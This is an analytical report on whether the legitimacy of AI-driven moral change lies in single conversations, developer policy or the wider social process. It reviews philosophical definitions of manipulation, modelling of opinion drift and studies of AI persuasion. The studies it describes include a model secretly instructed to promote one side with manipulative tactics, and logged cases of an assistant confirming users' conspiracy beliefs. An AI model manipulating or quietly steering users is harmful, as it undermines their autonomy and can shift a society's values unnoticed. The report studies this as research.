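# Whether legitimacy belongs to single persuasive acts or to whole social processes

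## The question and the three things that can be judged

People now talk through moral decisions with AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. One assistant can hold millions of these conversations, and a single company largely decides how it answers in all of them. Each conversation may be honest and balanced, yet together they may move a society's moral views in one direction. It is then unclear whether to judge the individual conversation, the way the company has the assistant answer everyone, or the whole process by which the society's views changed.

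The care example is an invented case in which ten million people a year ask the same assistant some version of one question: should they take a better job in a distant city or stay near an ailing parent? The assistant says nothing false. It covers the case for each option, recommends neither, and leaves the decision to the person who asked. But in every answer it gives the career slightly more attention, perhaps with an extra sentence on promotion prospects or a follow-up question about ambitions where it might have asked about the parent.

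A woman who reads such an answer and takes the job has no obvious complaint. She could have asked for more about her father. If a friend had given her the same advice with the same tilt, few people would call it wrong, since friends have leanings. Yet over some years her society might come to see moving away from a sick parent as ordinary and staying as an optional kindness, and much of that change might come from an emphasis nobody noticed. Perhaps nothing has gone wrong. If something has, the fault might lie in the answers themselves, each flawed too slightly to notice on its own, in the company's carelessness, or in the fact that so many people consult one adviser.

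The case is plausible. *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) begins with almost the same dilemma, a better-paid job in another city against a partner who prefers to stay, and points out that an answer can give considerations on both sides and still dwell on one of them. In the paper's experiment, 200 American adults gave advice on other people's dilemmas. Some first discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which the researchers had instructed not to recommend anything; the rest read a fixed AI-written text. Immediately afterwards, the people who had talked to a model gave more weight to personal interests, relative to ties with others, than the people who had only read. By the next task the difference had almost gone. The experiment therefore shows no lasting change in anyone's morality, still less in a society's. But a temporary shift in priorities can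 lead to a decision with lasting effects. Someone who has moved cities and given up her flat does not get it back when her earlier priorities return.

### Legitimacy and moral change

Here, a change in moral views is legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way, whether or not the new views are correct. This follows the word's use in politics, where a fair election can produce a bad government and a stolen one can put competent people in office. Similarly, a society might reach a true moral belief through fraud, or a false one through long, open argument in which everyone was heard.

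Keeping the two questions apart is useful in practice because people who have changed their values judge the change by the values they now hold. If the care example runs its course, the later generation will probably find the old view of a child's duty stifling, while the earlier one would have found the new view cold. Deciding which generation is right requires settling the moral question they disagree about, but both could at least examine how one view replaced the other. Legitimacy is still not a neutral notion, since people also disagree about which ways of changing minds are acceptable, and they can change their views about that too.

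Public acceptance is also separate from legitimacy as this report uses the word, although political scientists sometimes call a government legitimate when its people accept its rule. Acceptance is some evidence of legitimacy, and better evidence when people know what shaped their views and still endorse them. But a survey could not settle the question, because people may be content with a change only because they never learned what caused it, or because the influence that altered their views on care also altered their views on whom to trust. Anger proves little either, since many moral reforms began with a minority whom most people resented.

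Moral change is a shift in what a society's members believe is right, wrong or important. In *Mechanisms of Techno-Moral Change*, Danaher and Sætra (2023) likewise study "social morality", which is how people understand the good and the right and act on that understanding. They leave aside "ideal morality", which is what really is good and right and might never change. One of their cases is the mechanical ventilator. Once doctors could keep a body alive after the brain had stopped working, they could preserve organs for donation, and they had to ask whether doing so was permissible. Most ethicists concluded that it was, preferably with prior consent, and the concept of brain death emerged with that answer.

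The ventilator raised a new question that people could state and argue over, but no such question arises in the care example. There, the definition depends mostly on the word "important", because people may still believe that ambition is fine and that parents deserve care, and change only which one they put first when the two conflict.

A slight emphasis can change someone's values only if those values are not fixed. Nora Ammann (2023) argues in *Premise one: Values are malleable* that no realistic account of human beings can treat them as fixed. People have limited minds and keep meeting situations they have never considered, so they must sometimes form a new attitude on the spot. Early inclinations do not settle a person's later values. A child who hates violence may become a pacifist, or an adult who thinks that only a strong state can keep the peace. Some experiences, such as becoming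 a parent, change people in ways they could not have foreseen. People also sometimes set out to acquire a value they only half grasp, like someone who works at appreciating fine cooking before being able to enjoy it.

Ammann rejects the sceptic's reply that the later values were there all along and merely unfolded, because a person's mind would then have to represent, from the start, everything she will ever care about. That is hard to believe of a creature with limited powers. The point fits the care example, since few people of thirty have a settled view of what they would owe a parent with dementia. They face the question when the parent is diagnosed, which is also when they are likely to ask an assistant about it.

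If values have to change, being open to influence cannot itself be a defect, yet some changes seem acceptable and others do not. Suppose two brothers grew up believing that a child should stay near an ailing parent, and both now believe the opposite. The elder nursed their mother for two years. He discussed the question with her, with other carers and with a priest who disagreed with him, and he changed his mind slowly, going back on it twice. The younger joined a group whose leaders kept him from his family and short of sleep, and praised him whenever he called his parents a burden. Since the brothers now hold the same belief, the younger one's change must look worse because of how he came to it. One possible difference is how much each man controlled the change and could have reversed it.

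The people in the care example fall between the brothers. Nobody isolated them or wore them down, but they did not choose the emphasis in the answers they read and had no way of knowing it was there.

Designing an assistant to restore the older view would not be a safe remedy. *The Value Change Problem (sequence)*, the series that includes Ammann's essay, says that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes of value nor forestall legitimate ones. An assistant that steadily favoured family duty might hold back a change that the society would otherwise have reached by good argument.

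### Conversation, policy and process

A conversation-level test judges a single exchange by its method, intent, openness or effect on the person addressed. The usual charge is manipulation, roughly influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion. The evidence is the transcript and perhaps some knowledge of the person before and after the exchange. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of how people use language models in real life, includes such a rubric for deciding whether an assistant has distorted someone's values. Under this rubric, a user who reflects on the assistant's perspective, takes it in thoughtfully and feels that the new view is her own has learned something, even if she has reversed her position. An assessor who alleges distortion must trace it to the assistant's influence "within this interaction".

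The conversation with the woman who took the job passes easily, and the assessor could not tell from her transcript that the assistant has a lean. If she wrote three paragraphs about the job and one about her father, an answer that says more about the job is a response to what she wrote. Even if she wrote equally about both, an assistant with no lean would sometimes give an answer that says slightly more about her career. Questioning her would probably not help much, since in the experiment by Rahman and colleagues people's impressions of the assistants did not predict whose priorities changed.

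To find the lean, someone would have to look at the developer's policy, the training and instructions that determine how one AI system answers everyone who asks. An auditor could send the assistant the question thousands of times, vary the job and the illness, and compare how much attention each side gets. The auditor would also want to know whether the developer chose the lean, tolerated it or never noticed it.

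Developers already think partly in these terms. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave, treats decisions about how to respond as "more like policies than individual choices", because many people with different needs send similar messages. It recommends imagining 1,000 users who all send the same message, such as a question about which household chemicals produce a dangerous gas, where a few of them may mean harm. In the care example all thousand mean well and the possible fault is in the answer, so the exercise has to examine the answer's effect on them rather than their intentions. Anthropic recognises this problem too. It warns that a model which nudges people toward its own views could affect society far more than one individual doing the same, and it notes that the company can see patterns across many interactions that single conversations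 may not reveal. The company could find a lean toward careers this way if it looked for one.

OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In *Sharing the latest Model Spec*, the company tells its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda". In October 2026 it reorganised the whole document around five underlying values (*An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*), and a revision like that can change the answers of every assistant that follows it. The rule against agendas suits cases in which somebody chose the direction of the steering. In one such case, reported in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026), short chats with a chatbot set up to persuade shifted people's moral judgements, and the shift was still there 14 days later. The rule fits an unintended lean less well, because the lean steers people but may have no agenda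 behind it.

Judgments of the policy and of the conversations can diverge even when the transcripts stay the same. Suppose an internal memo revealed that the developer had tuned the assistant toward careers to please the large employers who buy its software. The policy would look much worse, though every transcript would read as before. A conversation-level test that counts intent would also need the memo, which is evidence from outside the conversation.

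A process-level standard judges how a whole society came to change its views, including who had influence and whether people were persuaded by reasons. The memo and the full set of transcripts are not enough to apply this standard. It also requires knowing what people believed about care before and after, whom else they consulted, and whether anyone was in a position to notice the drift and argue against it. The assistant's influence would also have to be separated from everything else. Danaher and Sætra do not presume that technology is the decisive factor in moral change, because ideologies, cultural institutions and material constraints also contribute. People might leave ailing parents more readily because rents near home had doubled, or because paid carers had become better and cheaper, and the assistant's emphasis might have added next to nothing.

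Other developers' behaviour matters too. Suppose a second, equally popular assistant leaned as far toward family. The first developer's policy would not change, but people would hear both emphases. Now suppose every popular assistant leaned toward careers. Rahman and colleagues found something like this on a small scale, where conversations with all three companies' models moved people's priorities in very similar directions. But the participants did not become detectably more alike in their values or the advice they gave, so someone checking only for growing uniformity would have missed the shift.

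There are at least five answers to the question of where legitimacy belongs:

- It belongs to the conversation, so a society's change of view is legitimate if the conversations that produced it were.
- It belongs to the developer's policy, so a fault in the policy can make the resulting change illegitimate even when each conversation passes its own test.
- It belongs to the social process, and conversations and policies count only for what they contribute to it.
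- Conversation, policy and process each have a legitimacy of their own, and a verdict on one does not settle the others.
- It belongs to none of them, because the only thing worth judging is whether the society's new moral views are better than its old ones.

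## How a single conversation is tested for manipulation

If legitimacy belongs to the single conversation, there has to be a way to tell legitimate conversations from illegitimate ones, and the usual test is to look for manipulation. Nagging, guilt trips, flattery and gaslighting are all called manipulation, but it is not obvious what they have in common. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026), most definitions treat manipulation as influence that bypasses reason, as trickery, or as pressure. Other philosophers combine these definitions, and a few think that no definition will cover every case.

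Each definition of manipulation requires different evidence when it is applied to a particular conversation. The care example is hard to judge under any of them, because the answer was accurate and only slightly favored the distant job.

### What different definitions look for

One test for manipulation is whether an influence changes what people do without passing through their thinking. Subliminal advertising would be a clear case if a cinema could flash "Drink Coke" on the screen too briefly for anyone to notice and people then went out and bought Coke, though it probably never worked that well. To apply the test, an assessor has to know the psychological route by which an influence worked. But hardly any everyday manipulation bypasses thinking. A man who makes his sister feel guilty for missing Christmas relies on her thinking about what he said. A looser definition could cover any non-rational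 influence, but it would then also cover graphic warnings about smoking and dressing up for a job interview.

The woman in the care example read some sentences and thought about them, so nothing bypassed her reason in the strict sense. Something may have bypassed it in the loose sense, because an extra sentence about promotion can make the job more vivid without telling her much. But mentioning the job first could also make it more vivid, and any answer has to mention something first.

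Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as hidden influence, which people are not aware of and could not easily become aware of. Their definition fits a surgeon who knows that patients agree more readily to an operation described as having a 90% survival rate than a 10% fatality rate, and who picks the wording that gets agreement. To apply the definition, the assessor needs to know what the patient noticed and could have found out. The standard sort of counterexample is a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone. They know exactly what he is doing and why, but many people would still call it manipulative.

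Hidden influence comes closer than most definitions to covering the care example, because the woman did not notice the emphasis. It is less clear whether she could easily have noticed it. She could have counted the sentences in her own answer, but she could not have discovered that everyone else's answer tilted the same way, because that is a fact about other conversations. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) quotes a fuller version of the definition, in which the influencer must also act intentionally and exploit a weakness in how the other person makes decisions. An emphasis that nobody chose does not meet that definition, because it is not intentional.

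Moti Gorin and Massimo Renzo look instead at how an influence relates to a person's reasons. For Gorin, manipulation is a process of influence that deliberately fails to track reasons. For Renzo, a manipulator intentionally interferes with someone's efforts to respond to their reasons, by using that person's own thinking. This explains how someone can think hard about a decision and still be manipulated. A landlord who wants a tenant out might truthfully mention every burglary on the street in the past ten years, expecting the tenant to move out of caution.

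To apply these accounts, an assessor has to know what the influencer was trying to do and which reasons the other person really had. One objection in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that reasons can be moral, prudential or of other kinds, and it is unclear which kind matters. Nagging is also a hard case, since a parent who buys the phone to get some peace has responded to a genuine reason. In the care example, the woman may have followed her prudential reasons well and her moral ones badly. To say so, an assessor would first have to decide how much she owed her father, and her society's views on that are changing. If nobody meant to interfere, the assessor can skip these questions, because both accounts require the interference to be deliberate.

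Robert Noggle proposed in 1996 that manipulation is a kind of trickery broader than deception. The manipulator tries to make someone's beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the standards that govern them. Iago, for example, gives Othello false beliefs about his wife, suspicions that the evidence does not support, and excessive jealousy. Attention also falls short of its standard when someone focuses too much on something less relevant to the choice. An assessor therefore needs to know what the right state of mind would have been or, in Noggle's version, what the influencer thought it would be.

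Michael Klenk's *Interpersonal Manipulation* offers a counterexample. Mark, a terrible cook, tells his wife Carola to eat the lunch he has made or he will hurt himself. He is trying to get her to eat, not to give her a false belief or an unsuitable emotion. Noggle's more recent answer, from 2025, is that manipulative pressure works by getting people to act against their own better judgement, so pressure and trickery both produce mistakes. But it is not obvious that Carola makes a mistake if she eats.

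Noggle's account explicitly covers attention, but to apply it to the care example an assessor would have to say how much attention a father's illness deserves in a six-paragraph answer. It would be hard to establish that the illness deserved slightly more than it got. Noggle's reliance on the influencer's own standards avoids that problem only by clearing the assistant of manipulation, because nobody at the company thought the answers overemphasized careers. Anne Barnhill, who holds a similar view, adds that the lapse must be of a kind that typically or probably goes against the person's self-interest. A better job may well be in the woman's self-interest, and any loss would fall on her father, who was not in the conversation.

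Other philosophers start from pressure. Ruth Faden, Tom Beauchamp and Nancy King describe a doctor who makes it clear that he will be upset if a patient refuses a drug. She is not convinced and could refuse, but she takes it to stay on good terms with him. An assessor checks for pressure by looking for a penalty that the influencer attaches to refusing. Misdirection involves no such penalty, so most of these philosophers treat pressure as only one form of manipulation. The care example contains no pressure, because the assistant attaches no penalty to staying.

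In *Rethinking Manipulation*, Klenk (2024) himself defines manipulation as influence that aims at some goal by means that were not chosen to reveal reasons to the other person. His best example, taken from Gorin, is a politician who cares nothing about the environment but wins votes with good arguments for protecting it, because good arguments happen to work on these voters. The arguments are sound and the voters reason well, yet she seems to be manipulating them. To apply Klenk's definition, an assessor has to know why she chose arguments over, say, insults.

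This account may cover too much. Someone who wears a suit to an interview chooses it for its effect, and the suit reveals hardly any reason to hire him. Klenk accepts that the definition risks classing too many generative AI systems as manipulative. In the care example, his test depends on why the extra sentence is there, which the woman's transcript would not show. The company might have trained the assistant on users' ratings, and users might have rated answers higher when they flattered their ambitions. The emphasis would then be there because it pleases, and it could count as manipulation although nobody planned it. Or the emphasis might be an accident of the training text, which perhaps contained far more career advice than advice on caring for the old. It would then serve no purpose and fall outside the definition.

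Shlomo Cohen doubts that any set of conditions will define manipulation. He thinks exchanges resemble clear cases of manipulation to varying degrees, with no sharp line between manipulative and innocent ones. On this view, the care example would be close to innocent, and the main objection to it would be its lack of transparency.

### Influence that nobody intends

Several of these accounts clear the care example on grounds of intention, so it matters how much intention manipulation requires. Kate Manne describes a woman called Joan who gives extravagant presents to relatives who neglect her. Joan may plausibly be trying to make them feel guilty without realizing it. Marcia Baron thinks manipulation requires only that someone want her way and be reckless about how she gets it. But even Joan has a mind and could have a hidden motive, whereas an algorithm that tests thousands of page designs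 and keeps the ones that hold people's attention may, without any intention, arrive at what a con man would have chosen.

One can drop the requirement that manipulation be intentional, or keep it and conclude that systems without intentions never manipulate anyone. Many philosophers find both options unappealing. A softer position is that machines manipulate in a looser sense, or that their influence merely resembles manipulation. Klenk replaces intention with function. YouTube's "watch next" feature functions to keep people watching, and it chooses videos regardless of whether the viewer has any reason to watch them. Another approach is to call a system manipulative if its designers took too little care to prevent it from influencing people in manipulative ways. The fault would then lie in the designers' policy, though it would show up in conversations.

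Engineers need something they can measure. Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an influence if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective. They add that this definition doesn't imply that the system has a mind, and doesn't excuse its designers. They distinguish intent from incentive, which exists whenever influencing people would earn the system more reward in training. A system may have an incentive without ever learning to act on it.

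One possible sign of intent is adaptation. Suppose the assistant's extra sentence about promotion stopped moving people toward the job. If the assistant then found another way to move them, it would seem to have been pursuing that result, whereas if it kept writing the same sentence, its lean toward the job would look more like a habit. This check is hard to run on a language model because whatever picture of the world the model has is hard to access. It also requires many conversations under altered conditions, so an assessor with only one transcript could not run it.

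### True reasons, chosen selectively

A person can manipulate someone using only sound arguments. Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, describes Anna, who is strongly pro-choice, discussing abortion with Bob. She knows facts about fetal development that would make him hesitate, but she keeps them to herself because she thinks he would be wrong to hesitate.

Breakey calls this rational manipulation and gives it five conditions:

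1. Anna aims to persuade Bob of something.
2. She believes it and thinks it justified.
3. She knows of true information that he might take as important evidence against it.
4. She deliberately leaves that information out, because she fears it would mislead him.
5. Bob has no compelling reason to expect the omission, as he would have with a salesman.

Breakey thinks that Anna normally wrongs Bob even if she is right about abortion. Bob agreed to a discussion, and would hardly have agreed to one in which she managed what he learned. She also substitutes her judgement for his on a matter he can think about himself, and anything he does because of the resulting belief is less his own choice. Her method would stop working if she announced it, so it fails what Breakey calls a "sunlight test".

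The care example would be a case of this kind if the company wanted people to take the jobs and trained the assistant never to mention that they might be entitled to paid leave to look after a parent, because knowing this might keep them at home. Every sentence in the answer could still be true. In the example as it stands, the assistant covers the case for both options and argues for neither.

The answer does give one option more room, but Breakey expressly excludes this from rational manipulation. Nobody has unlimited time, so a speaker may emphasize some evidence or build an argument around the points they find most telling. This excuse is weaker in long or repeated discussions, because at some point there was time to mention the missing fact. Someone who talks to the assistant about her father every week for a year therefore has a better complaint than someone who asks once. Breakey's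 point concerns what each listener eventually hears, so the complaint of someone who asks once is no stronger just because the company answers ten million people a year.

Defenders of nudges, the small changes in presentation that steer people's choices, make a more general argument for tolerating emphasis. They point out that some emphasis is unavoidable, since a cafeteria manager has to put something at eye level. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good reply. Passengers on a packed subway train cannot help bumping into each other, but this does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for a job out of the door just as it closes. The reply works against people who choose the emphasis. If an emphasis that nobody chose keeps steering people the same way, nobody has deliberately pushed them, but someone should still look into the cause.

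So a slight imbalance of attention is probably not manipulation by itself. It could become manipulation if somebody chose it to steer people, or if it grew so large that the answer misrepresented the choice. For smaller imbalances, no standard of balance is precise enough to show that a single answer is at fault. Equal length would be the wrong standard, because a father's second stroke deserves more space than a dental plan.

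### Tests on AI systems

People who evaluate AI models cannot wait for philosophers to agree on what manipulation is, so they pick features they can count. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), from Google DeepMind, reports nine experiments on Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Each participant gave an opinion, on a scale from 0 to 100, about a public policy, two investment funds or two food supplements. About a third then read a set of cards. The rest talked for at least five exchanges with the model, which had a hidden instruction to promote one side. In one version, the researchers told the model to use manipulative tactics. In the other, they gave it the goal without any tactics and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive anyone. Afterwards participants gave their opinion again and could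 act on it, for instance by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

The researchers measured method and effect separately. To measure method, they had another language model search the public policy conversations for eight tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false promises, false urgency and attempts to make people doubt their own perceptions. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of responses when Gemini was told to manipulate, and in 8.8% when Gemini was given only the goal. To measure effect, they compared participants' changes in opinion and behaviour with those of the people who had read the cards.

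More frequent use of manipulative tactics did not consistently go with larger changes of opinion. On public policy, both versions of the model shifted opinions more than the cards did, with no significant difference between them, although one used the tactics more than three times as often. In the finance experiments, the version instructed to manipulate was better at strengthening opinions people already leaned toward, but no better at reversing them. In the health experiments, it was the only version that reversed more opinions than the cards did, and the version given only a goal strengthened existing preferences less than the cards did. Appeals to fear and guilt were correlated with less change of mind, but the model may have used guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

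An assessor who only counted tactics would have judged the restrained version of Gemini much less manipulative, and would have missed most of its effect on people's opinions about public policy. The same assessor would find nothing in the care example, because slight imbalance is not one of the eight tactics. Comparing the conversation with the cards might not reveal the imbalance either, because the cards were one-sided. That was a sensible way to measure what a conversation adds to a biased text, but it made selective presentation part of the study's baseline. Akbulut and colleagues recognise that low-level harm to individuals may add up to large-scale harm to a society, and that experiments on one person and one model only partly address the manipulation of groups.

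In these experiments, someone had given the model a side to promote. *Who's in Charge?*, by Mrinank Sharma of Anthropic and three colleagues, examined ordinary use in a sample of about 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude in one week of December 2025. A small model first removed conversations with little relevance, such as purely technical ones, leaving 110,233. Claude Opus 4.5 then rated each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe on three risks: that the user would come away with a distorted picture of reality, hand over moral judgements to the AI, or hand over decisions that ought to express the user's own values. The researchers call these risks "disempowerment potential" because a transcript seldom shows what the user's values are or what the user did next.

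Only about one in 1,300 conversations (0.076%) were rated as carrying a severe risk of leaving the user with a distorted picture of reality. Severe ratings for the other two risks were rarer, though each appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle were rated moderate or severe, compared with under 1% of those on software development. Much of the flagged behavior was blatant, such as Claude telling users that the conspiracies against them were "CONFIRMED", calling their partners narcissists, and writing complete messages that the users apparently sent unchanged.

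There was less evidence that a risk had materialised. In 0.048% of conversations users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief, and in 0.018% they seemed to have acted against their own values, often with regret afterwards. The researchers found no case of a distorted value judgement, but they warn against reading much into that, because such a case would show up only if the user recognised it and told Claude in the same conversation. Users' approval can't fill this gap, since in a separate sample of rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk got a thumbs-up more often than average.

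The woman's conversation would almost certainly get the lowest rating. The instructions for rating moral judgements assign "none" to an answer that offers several perspectives without a directive judgement. For decisions, one example of "none" is an assistant asking a user who is unsure about a job offer what matters to her and what worries her about it. "Mild" includes subtle influence on someone's values, but the rater has to notice it. Opus also could not reliably detect a lean much smaller than one level, because its ratings often differed from human ratings by a level. In a check on 50 conversations, the two matched exactly about 74% of the time and were within one level about 96% of the time.

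Rating conversations one at a time can also miss a tilt that occurs once in each of ten million conversations, even if the ratings improve, because the pattern is visible only when the conversations are compared. The instructions tell the rater to consider how densely problems occur, and one instance in twenty or more messages does not generally count as a pattern. *Who's in Charge?* also used a model to group similar conversations and summarise each group, but the groups it describes contain only conversations already rated moderate or severe. A tilt would not appear in them if every conversation containing it were rated "none". The researchers acknowledge that they could not follow users from one conversation to the next. Doing so would help to find people whom an assistant had influenced repeatedly, but it would not reveal the lean in the care example if each person asked only once.

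An exchange fails these tests, philosophical or practical, only if something about the exchange itself counts against it, such as a threat, a missing fact or a tactic on a list. The fault may lie in someone's purpose or in how a company trained the model, but it still has to make this exchange a bad one. If an assessor finds no such fault in the woman's conversation, and gets the same result for everyone else who asked, all ten million conversations pass. This procedure could miss what Benn and Lazar call stochastic manipulation, which is unlikely to change any one person's behaviour but can change a group's.

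## How small shifts in many conversations add up or cancel

Even if each of ten million conversations passes its test, their combined effect may still be unknown. Small influences on many people sometimes cancel almost completely and sometimes add up in full, depending on how the influences on different people are related. Working out which happens in the care example requires some numbers.

We can score the weight a person gives to family duty, when it conflicts with her career, from 0 to 100. A conversation with the assistant might lower her score if she finds the sentence about promotion exciting, or raise it if she finds the sentence crass and rings her father. Suppose these shifts have a standard deviation of 5 points, so that roughly two people in three move by less than 5 points. All the figures for the care example are invented, and only experiments can show how far real conversations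 move people.

### Independent and shared shifts

If the shifts average zero and are independent of one another, they cancel. The average shift over N people then has a standard error of 5/√N, which is about 0.0016 points for ten million people. Many people have changed their minds, some by 10 points or more, but the society's average has hardly moved.

If every conversation also shares a lean of half a point toward the career, the society's average falls by 0.5, whether a thousand people ask or ten million. More people make the random part of the average smaller but don't change the lean, which at ten million is over 300 times the standard error. The lean is barely noticeable among individuals: out of every 100 people who ask, about 54 come away giving family duty less weight and 46 giving it more, compared with 50 and 50 without the lean.

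Shifts can also fail to cancel when the assistant has no lasting lean at all. Everyone who asks in the same month talks to the same version of it. One version might happen to be warm about ambition and the next warm about parents, with no tendency either way over many versions. People's shifts are then slightly correlated. Write σ for the standard deviation of the individual shifts and ρ for the correlation between any two people's shifts. Adding up the variances (squared standard deviations) of N people and the covariances of all the pairs, then dividing by N², gives:

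variance of the mean = σ²[(1 − ρ)/N + ρ]

As N grows, the term divided by N shrinks toward zero, leaving σ²ρ. With σ = 5 and ρ = 0.01, that is 0.25, so the average has a standard deviation of about 0.5 points. A correlation of 0.01 is far too weak to notice by comparing two people, but it makes the average of ten million people vary as much as the average of 100 independent people. A society that spends a year with one version would typically lean by around half a point, in a direction that nobody chose.

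The effect is familiar from research on group decisions. In the simulations in *Impact of correlated information on pioneering decisions*, a majority vote among the first people to decide was less accurate than one randomly chosen person, even when people's information was only modestly correlated.

Accidental leans cancel over time if each new version's lean is independent of the last. Four versions a year would then cut the standard deviation of the yearly average from 0.5 to 0.25. But a new version trained on much the same text may inherit the old lean, and a competitor's model may share it. Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion*, had nine language models from five families rewrite people's social media posts on contested topics, with instructions to preserve what the writer meant. The rewritten posts still drifted, for example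 toward gun control and against atheism, and the different families mostly drifted in similar directions. The researchers suspect that overlapping training data is the cause. If that is right, spreading ten million people over five assistants would cancel less of the lean than it would if the assistants' leans were independent.

How hard would the lean be to find? A researcher could have one group talk to the assistant and another to a version without the lean, and compare how far their views moved. *Statistical primer* gives the usual formula for the number of people needed in each group:

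n = 2σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/Δ²

Δ is the difference to detect, here 0.5. The value z₁ is 1.960 for a 5% significance level, the chance of reporting a difference when none exists. The value z₂ is 0.842 for 80% power, the chance of detecting a real difference of this size. Each group therefore needs 2 × 25 × 2.802²/0.25, or about 1,570 people.

A study of that size is feasible. Google DeepMind's experiments on manipulation with Gemini had more than three times as many participants in total. But the calculation holds only if the researcher measures each person's view before and after the conversation. If she measured it only afterwards, she would have to detect the half-point shift amid ordinary disagreement about family duty. With a standard deviation of 20 points between people, she would need about 25,000 people per group. She would also need a version of the assistant that she knew had no lean, and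 to make one she would have to decide what counts as balanced. The woman deciding about the job has only one conversation to go on, which is too few to detect a shift this small.

### From half a point to a decision

A shift of half a point on a 100-point scale makes no difference to most people. But people deciding whether to move house either go or stay, so a shift that small can decide the matter for someone who was nearly undecided.

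Suppose views follow a bell curve centred on 50 with a standard deviation of 20, and people below 50 take the distant job while people above 50 stay. Near the middle, each point on the scale holds about 2% of the population. A lean of half a point therefore moves about 1% of people across the threshold, or about 100,000 of the ten million who ask each year.

The random shifts move many more people than that. Without the lean, about 390,000 people would cross the threshold toward taking the job during their conversation, and about as many would cross it toward staying. With the lean, the numbers are roughly 440,000 and 340,000. Neither the company nor any of the 440,000 can tell which of them would have stayed without the lean.

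The 1% depends heavily on where the threshold lies. If only people below 10 would leave an ailing parent, the same lean would change about 13,500 decisions a year. A lean changes more decisions in a society that is evenly split about care than in one that already agrees. Tsirtsis and colleagues found a similar pattern when they simulated opinion on a social network. The AI's lean moved the average furthest when the population was almost evenly divided and the lean favoured the smaller side.

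### When people also learn from each other

So far, the people in the example have talked only to the assistant. The standard way to add their conversations with sisters, colleagues and neighbours is the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot proposed in 1974. The model represents each person's view as a number. In each round, everyone replaces their number with a weighted average of their own number and those of the people they listen to. The weights stay the same throughout.

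If everyone can influence everyone else at least indirectly, and some people keep part of their own view each round, the group ends in agreement. The final view is a weighted average of the starting views, and a person's weight in it measures her influence. *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) works through a case with three people in a row, where the middle person listens to both neighbours and they listen only to her. Each round, everyone takes an equal average of their own view and the views they hear. The middle person's starting view counts for 3/7 of the outcome and the others' for 2/7 each. Her extra influence comes entirely from her position, not from better arguments.

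This model can include an assistant as a source that everyone hears and whose view never changes. Suppose the population's average view starts at 50, the source's view is 25, and everyone gives the source 2% of their attention. If everyone in the population has equal influence, the average drops by half a point in the first round, the same as the lean in the earlier calculation. Each later round closes 2% of the remaining gap. After n rounds the gap is 0.98ⁿ of its original size, so it halves after about 34 rounds, when the average is near 37.5.

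In the DeGroot model, everyone eventually agrees completely with the source. A smaller weight only delays this, because the model has no opposing influence. The model doesn't specify how long a round lasts. If a round is a month, people get halfway to agreement in under three years. If it is a year, most of the original participants will have retired by the halfway point.

Real assistants do change, partly because developers train them on what people write. Let people give the source weight a in each round, and let the source give the people's average weight b. If the people start at x₀ and the source at m₀, both end at:

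(b·x₀ + a·m₀)/(a + b)

Suppose a population starts at 50 and a source at 25, and in each round people give the source's view weight a while the source gives theirs weight b. If a and b are both 2%, they meet halfway, at 37.5. If b is 18% instead, they meet at 47.5, and if b is only 0.2%, they meet at about 27. So in this simple model, an assistant that learns quickly from its users has less influence on where they end up than one that learns slowly. But the source's share of the final view is a/(a + b), which doesn't depend on the size of the population, so when a equals b, one company's assistant has as much influence as ten million people combined.

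Golub and Jackson (2010), in *Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds*, identify this situation as the obstacle to a wise crowd. They suppose that everyone starts with an independent estimate of some quantity's true value, that these estimates are right on average, and that people then update by DeGroot's rule. A large society converges on the truth if and only if the influence of its most influential member shrinks toward zero as the society grows, because otherwise that member's initial error continues to affect the consensus.

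A small group can do the same damage together. Golub and Jackson show that such a group prevents a society from reliably reaching the truth if it keeps getting some minimum share of everyone's attention, even indirectly, however large the society becomes. Suppose the truth is 0 and everyone believes it except the group's members, who believe 1. After one round of listening, every outsider is off by at least the group's share of attention. The error lasts, because a group with too little influence to keep outsiders wrong would also have too little to correct them.

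A popular assistant with a fixed view violates this condition. The implications for the care example are less clear, because the theorem is about accuracy and there may be no correct weight to give family duty. The theorem also assumes that people's initial errors average zero. If everyone starts with the same prejudice against old people, that assumption fails, and even a perfectly equal network will preserve the prejudice. The condition is still useful for describing who had influence, which a process-level standard would have to examine even on questions without a right answer.

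### Feedback between people and models

A source can change a society's final view even if it starts with no view of its own. In *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge*, Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues (2026) add an AI system to the DeGroot model. The system starts with no beliefs, trains on people's beliefs and feeds a blend of them back. They compare the society's final view with the plain average of everyone's initial beliefs.

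Suppose a society has two groups that mostly talk among themselves, and the larger has two-thirds of the people. If the larger group supplies more than four-fifths of the training weight, and both groups rely on the AI equally, the society ends up further from the plain average than it would without AI. Greater separation between the groups makes this worse. Weighting the training toward the smaller group can help when separation is moderate, but it can overshoot. In the care example, people who spend their evenings nursing a parent probably write less online than people who spend them building a career. An assistant trained on what both groups write could then reduce the carers' influence even if nothing it wrote about them was unfair.

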